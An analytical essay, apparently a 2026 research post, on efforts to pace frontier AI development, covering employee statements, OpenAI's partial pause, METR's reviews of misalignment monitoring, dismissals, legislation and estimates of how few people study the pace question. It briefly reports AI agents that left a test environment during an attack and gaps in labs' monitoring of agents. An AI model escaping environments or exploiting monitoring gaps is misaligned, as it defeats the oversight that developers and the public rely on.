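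A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn profiles that puts signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the list is better evidence of concern among leading researchers than of what most employees think.

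The signatories also disagreed with one another, so we can't assume that all 1,324 wanted slower progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

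Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had discussed this need with White House officials. Altman later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society has time to protect itself against new capabilities. OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so it was not purely a message from employees to their employers.

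The companies were waiting for the government to build the tools. In September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework themselves, immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A private agreement could conflict with competition law, a difficulty that one OpenAI signatory mentioned.

### OpenAI's partial pause

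OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own. In July it disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had left a test environment. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in a different model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

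OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. As of August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone took about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

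The pause is evidence that a company can slow down unilaterally despite competition, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept a long slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level, then released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. The release came 27 days after the first warning. Under OpenAI's rules, the length of a halt depends largely on how soon the company is satisfied with safeguards it specifies itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company is now rewriting those rules.

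### What outside reviewers found

In its July Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

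That reason weakens with each more capable model, so the reassurance may not last long if progress is fast. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

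METR can publish criticism, but Anthropic's executives decide whether to continue. Outside tests can still reveal gaps in a company's safeguards. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when a three-week outside test began. By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

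In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, none of which covers whether the next model should come sooner or later.

### Resignations, dismissals and interests

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned in September. Coxon wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly," Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who had also signed and had access to much the same information, publicly agreed that the risk was grave but stayed, believing that Anthropic was trying its best.

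David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI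 says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, future reviews will be less informative whatever the reason for the dismissals, because outside reviewers learn much of what they know from employees.

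The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio went further than Coxon in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit. Departures can warn the public and make it harder for a company to recruit, but they also leave decisions to the least worried people, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Companies can also call for oversight while lobbying against particular forms of it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a national framework that builds on state safety laws. A company can support oversight and still prefer one federal rule to many state ones, but until Congress passes a federal rule, defeating state audits leaves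 the company to judge itself.

### What governments propose

The US government already affects when the public gets new models. In summer 2026, as Nolan reported, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The administration published few rules for these decisions. Delaying a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.

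Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would give the government more lasting powers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

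The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time, so a limit that looks cautious when Congress passes the law could come too late.

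British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on November 30 that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would set international principles for human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures could help governments enforce a slower pace later, but Burnham has not proposed a limit on the speed of AI development.

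President Donald Trump's position has shifted more in tone than in policy. In September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In October, he set up a task force on superintelligence. He then said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Later in November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a law limiting the pace of AI progress would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

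## Counting strategy work against capability work

Companies and governments don't have to work out whether the world would benefit from faster or slower AI progress overall. Some people study that question, and we can estimate how many there are for each person making AI more capable. The estimate is very rough, partly because it depends on whom we count.

### Whom to include

The largest group is everyone who works on AI safety and governance, including engineers who test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon and officials who enforce the European Union's AI Act. Some of these people do strategy work, such as forecasting how soon China would catch up if American companies paused. Fewer still study whether a faster or slower pace would benefit the world, as Bostrom and Jones do. Someone can spend years on export controls for chips without asking whether AI should come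 sooner, so the size of the largest group is a poor measure of how much attention that question gets.

### The 2025 field survey

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people working half-time count as one full-time equivalent.) The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

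The author listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The final figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on that information.

Several commenters thought the total was too low. The survey lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter believed Google DeepMind's team had more than 40. The author had tried to count only teams that work on safety full-time, and agreed that many other employees might contribute some of the time. University researchers are also easy to miss if their department has no connection with a safety organisation.

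Another commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 the author thought fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but the new survey puts that number above 100. If the author keeps finding people who were missed in earlier counts, the present count may be 50 to 100 percent too low. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the new survey uses each organisation's present size for every earlier year. For example, it counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

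In a column about the companies, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) similarly suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

According to the survey, technical safety staff had grown by about 21 percent a year, while a commenter estimated 30 to 40 percent for capability researchers. A workforce doubles every 3.6 years at 21 percent growth and every 2.3 at 35 percent. If those rates held, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would fall by about a tenth each year.

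### Strategy teams inside the companies

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 under Jack Clark, one of its founders. The Institute had around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic formed it from three existing teams, which test the limits of its models, study how people use AI and track AI's effects on the economy. The Institute was also starting to forecast AI progress and study how AI will affect the legal system.

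One of its founding questions is who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves, and how to govern them. The announcement doesn't include the question of whether such self-improvement should happen sooner or later. Probably only a few of the 30 people study the pace question directly, though the others' work can help them. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Outsiders could then see more of what drives the pace, but they would still have to judge whether that pace was good.

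OpenAI's Strategic Futures team began in July under Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Its remit covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labour market and relations between AI companies and governments (Ball 2026, *That Untravell'd World*). By August the team had a single overarching question, about preserving individual rights and agency once AI becomes transformative (Ball 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). Ball considers the concentration of power the largest and most serious long-run risk.

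The team's published work fits that description. In October, the team's blog, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, published an essay on the future of the firm. In November, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) discussed how people can keep control of their institutions. The pace of AI affects the balance of power, but it isn't the team's main question. Ball calls the group "a small team".

Such teams may not last, so a count made in one year can be badly out of date the next. In *OpenAI权力洗牌*, a Chinese article on changes at OpenAI, 徐 (2026) reports that the company formed a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and was reportedly leaving by July. Outside the companies, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024.

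### How many people do capability work?

Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. *Pacing the Frontier* implies a similar number, about 5,400, if its 533 Anthropic signatories were 9.8 percent of the company's staff. The same calculation gives about 10,000 each for OpenAI and Google, though the Google figure can only refer to its AI staff. The total for the three would be about 25,000.

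AI companies have grown much faster than the safety field. Anthropic's headcount reached 300, apparently in late 2023 (Pasricha, *Pro Weekly*), so it grew about seventeenfold in two and a half years. The survey's estimate for all of AI safety and governance grew less than threefold between 2022 and 2025.

These totals include salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers, so we assume that between a fifth and three fifths of the 25,000 people do capability work, which gives 5,000 to 15,000. We then double this range to 10,000 to 30,000 to include Meta, Chinese developers and the rest of the industry. Both the shares and the doubling are assumptions.

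Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If the rest went to capability work, capability work got nearly 16 times as much computing power as safety work.

Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 6 percent figure comes from staff's best efforts to label one week's work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic warned that the share doesn't measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models. That warning applies even more to strategy work, most of which needs hardly any computing power.

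The 6 percent is still a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and Gan calculates from its accounts that at least 73 percent of its computing costs in the first half of the year went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, the 6 percent for safety came to about $240 million that quarter. The real figure is probably lower, because the 73 percent also includes serving free users and the company's internal use of its models.

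### A low and a high estimate

We can estimate how many people do strategy work from the survey's list of organisations. The low estimate starts with the 16 people at three organisations that specialise in it: Forethought (8), the AI Futures Project (5) and AI Impacts (3).

The survey leaves out most of the economists and philosophers who model how fast AI should progress, because they work at universities. Gan's reference list includes at least 17 people outside these three organisations who have written since 2023 about trading speed against safety or about when to adopt or regulate AI. Adding Growiec, Prettner and Häggström makes at least 20. If each spends a tenth of their time on the question, they add 2 full-time equivalents, which brings the low estimate to 18.

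The high estimate is more generous at each step:

1. Add everyone the survey lists at eight more organisations that do some strategy work. These are GovAI (40), Epoch AI's forecasters (20), Open Philanthropy (15), the Center on Long-Term Risk (5), Rethink Priorities (5), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's advocacy staff (5), the Transformative Futures Institute (4) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (3). The total rises from 16 to 113.
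2. Add a year's growth at 30 percent, the survey's rate for non-technical work, to reach 147.
3. Double this to allow for the largest suggested undercount, giving 294.
4. Add the Anthropic Institute's 30 people and assume 10 for OpenAI's team, giving 334.
5. Assume that the 20 academics spend half their time on the subject, which adds 10. The total is about 340.

To estimate how many people study whether faster AI progress is beneficial, we have to guess how strategy staff divide their time. For the low estimate, we count half the time of the 16 specialists and add 2 for the academics, which makes 10. For the high estimate, we count only a quarter of the time of the 334 staff, because most of them work at organisations with broader interests. Adding 10 for the academics makes about 90.

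| Group | Low estimate | High estimate | Per capability worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety and governance | 1,100 | 2,800 | 1 in 27 to 1 in 4 |
| Strategy work | 18 | 340 | 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 29 |
| Whether the pace is beneficial | 10 | 90 | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 110 |

(The high figure for the largest group adds a year's growth to the survey, doubles the result and includes the company teams. The ratios compare the low estimates to 30,000 capability workers and the high estimates to 10,000.)

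Taking the geometric mean of the low and high estimates, about 30 people study the pace question and 17,000 do capability work, or one for every 580. Better information could easily change that ratio severalfold. But even at the high estimate for strategy work, more than 100 people are making AI more capable for each person studying whether to do so faster.

### What a headcount misses

The count leaves out company leaders, who also think about the pace of AI progress. Amodei has written two long essays on it, and Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* has a section on pacing self-improving AI. An hour of Pachocki's attention may affect OpenAI's decisions more than a year of work by someone outside the company. Companies and governments also produce analysis they never publish, so the true number could be higher than any outsider's estimate.

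Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). IT之家 reports that the share was below 1 percent in February, and that Anthropic measured it by taking about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouping them by type. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. An outside check would be useful because Claude was grading work done by Claude.

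If AI helps capability researchers more than strategists, a headcount understates the imbalance. Cotra guessed that AI multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. If it only doubles what a strategist can do, strategy's share of the labour falls from one in 580 to one in 2,900.

But strategists may get a good deal of help from AI too. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write simulation code and edit the draft, and produced four related papers in October and November 2026. AI can greatly speed up the mathematics of the pace question, but it can't as easily supply the missing facts, such as how quickly safety research reduces risk.

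### What an answer would be worth

A small number of people may be enough to work on a question. When commenters on the 2025 survey asked for a fair comparison, its author gave two extremes: the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 workers, and the law of gravitation, with one. It is more useful to ask how much knowing the answer would improve decisions.

Suppose that, compared with continuing at the present pace, slowing AI down has a 60 percent chance of making the world 2 units better off and a 40 percent chance of making it 2 units worse off. Someone who has to decide now should slow down, because the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Someone who could first learn whether slowing down would help would do it only if it did, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The difference, 0.8, is the value of the information.

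We then have to multiply by the chance that anyone acts on it. If that chance is 5 percent, the information is worth 0.04.

This calculation assumes that people would slow down if they learned nothing more, since that is the better bet on the present odds. Most developers aren't slowing down. If they would act on a definite answer, giving them one would be worth the full 1.2. But they could get 0.4 of that today by slowing down on the present odds, which requires persuading them rather than doing more research.

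Real studies can also be wrong. One that gives the correct answer 80 percent of the time is worth 0.4, half as much as certainty. One that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing. If it advises against slowing down, the odds become even and slowing down is still no worse than carrying on, so the study never gives anyone a reason to change course. For an accuracy *q* of at least 0.6, the value is

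2*q* − 1.2.

The first few researchers in a field may therefore add nothing to the decision, even if the next few add a lot. People who judge the field by its early results could close it just before it became useful.

To compare this with the cost, suppose one unit is one percentage point of extinction risk, or 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. A study with 80 percent accuracy and a one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing the decision would save an expected 32,000 lives (0.4 × 0.001 × 80 million). If the study took a hundred researchers five years, at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $150 million. American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, so the study would have to save 15 lives to justify that cost.

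That comparison strongly favours hiring more people, but its stakes are invented, and at 80 million lives per percentage point, almost any work on extinction risk would look worth funding. The same $150 million could pay for safety research instead. To justify more strategy work, we need some reason to think the extra researchers would make the answer more reliable or make someone more likely to act on it.

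Some facts are also more useful to know than others. Gan considers a regulator that must set how a developer divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. In the main case, the regulator's rule leaves the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best rule would. Knowing in advance whether safety research also speeds up capabilities would eliminate this excess, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

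When safety research also advances capabilities, a given rule delays AI less and burdens customers less, so the regulator could have required more safety. Learning how productive safety research is, by contrast, barely changes which rule is best. Gan assumes this information is free and perfect, and considers only 13 possibilities for how safety research works. The analysis is also about how to divide computing power, and the productivity of safety research matters much more for deciding how long to wait before a launch.

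### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer if it is coming anyway. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

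Jones then allows for the possibility that the money does little good. In the main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. If only people alive today count, optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If an equal number of future people count too, optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent.

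Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

A simple approximation shows when spending is a waste. Let *ξ* be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, *T* the number of years available and *W* the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output. It is best to spend nothing if

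*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8 percent of output to zero.

One percent of American output is about $290 billion a year. At $300,000 a year each, the 1,100 people in the field survey would cost $330 million, roughly a thousandth as much. Adding Anthropic's computing for safety research, at up to about $1 billion a year, brings the total to at most about $1.3 billion, still less than a hundredth of the $290 billion. Growiec and Prettner also find that spending on AI safety is tiny, even compared with what the AI industry spends on research.

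Jones's results show why some strategy work is valuable. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk could be 15.8 percent of output or nothing, depending on how effective the spending is, and finding out would cost far less than either mistake. The results don't show that the world needs $290 billion worth of strategists, because Jones is estimating the value of reducing the risk.

### Would anyone act on the answer?

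The pessimistic view is that companies already know enough to slow down, but competition prevents them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, already wants a slower pace, so he would learn nothing new from another paper recommending one. In October, Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. He also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with such commitments would find it very expensive to act on evidence that slower progress was better.

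Officials have their own reasons to ignore long-run analysis. Ball's November essay describes how AI systems keep creating new emergencies, as in October, when they found flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. He expects much of AI policy "to be made amid this clamor."

The optimistic view is that the existing analysis isn't yet good enough to act on, and that more people would improve it. The mistake in Bostrom's table of waits went unnoticed until a commenter found it, and Growiec and Prettner's conclusion depends heavily on how their model values a year of life. When only a few dozen people study a question, hardly anyone is free to check their work. A government would be right to hesitate before basing a law on this analysis.

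The results also have more potential users than they did a few years ago. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Directors who wanted to slow down could cite that duty, though it doesn't require them to slow down. Someone also has to work out where to set the thresholds IFP proposed.

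A White House agreement of September 2026 left a similar gap. Six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but, as Gan notes, the agreement doesn't set aside any computing power for safety research. In Gan's model, if capability work uses more than about 64 percent of a developer's computing power, the developer loses less by taking the extra power for safety research from capability work than from customers. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may be above that level. A negotiator could use a specific answer like this, even if no company would adopt it alone.

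The pessimists are probably right about a company deciding by itself, since its rivals would gain from its restraint. Their case is weaker for rules that bind everyone, because governments writing such rules have to decide how long a slowdown should last and what should end it. More analysis is most likely to help with those decisions.

Giving existing researchers better data might make that analysis more reliable than doubling their number would. Anthropic says its Institute has access to information that only the builders of frontier systems possess. Outside researchers are freer to reach conclusions the company would dislike, but they often have to guess at the inputs.
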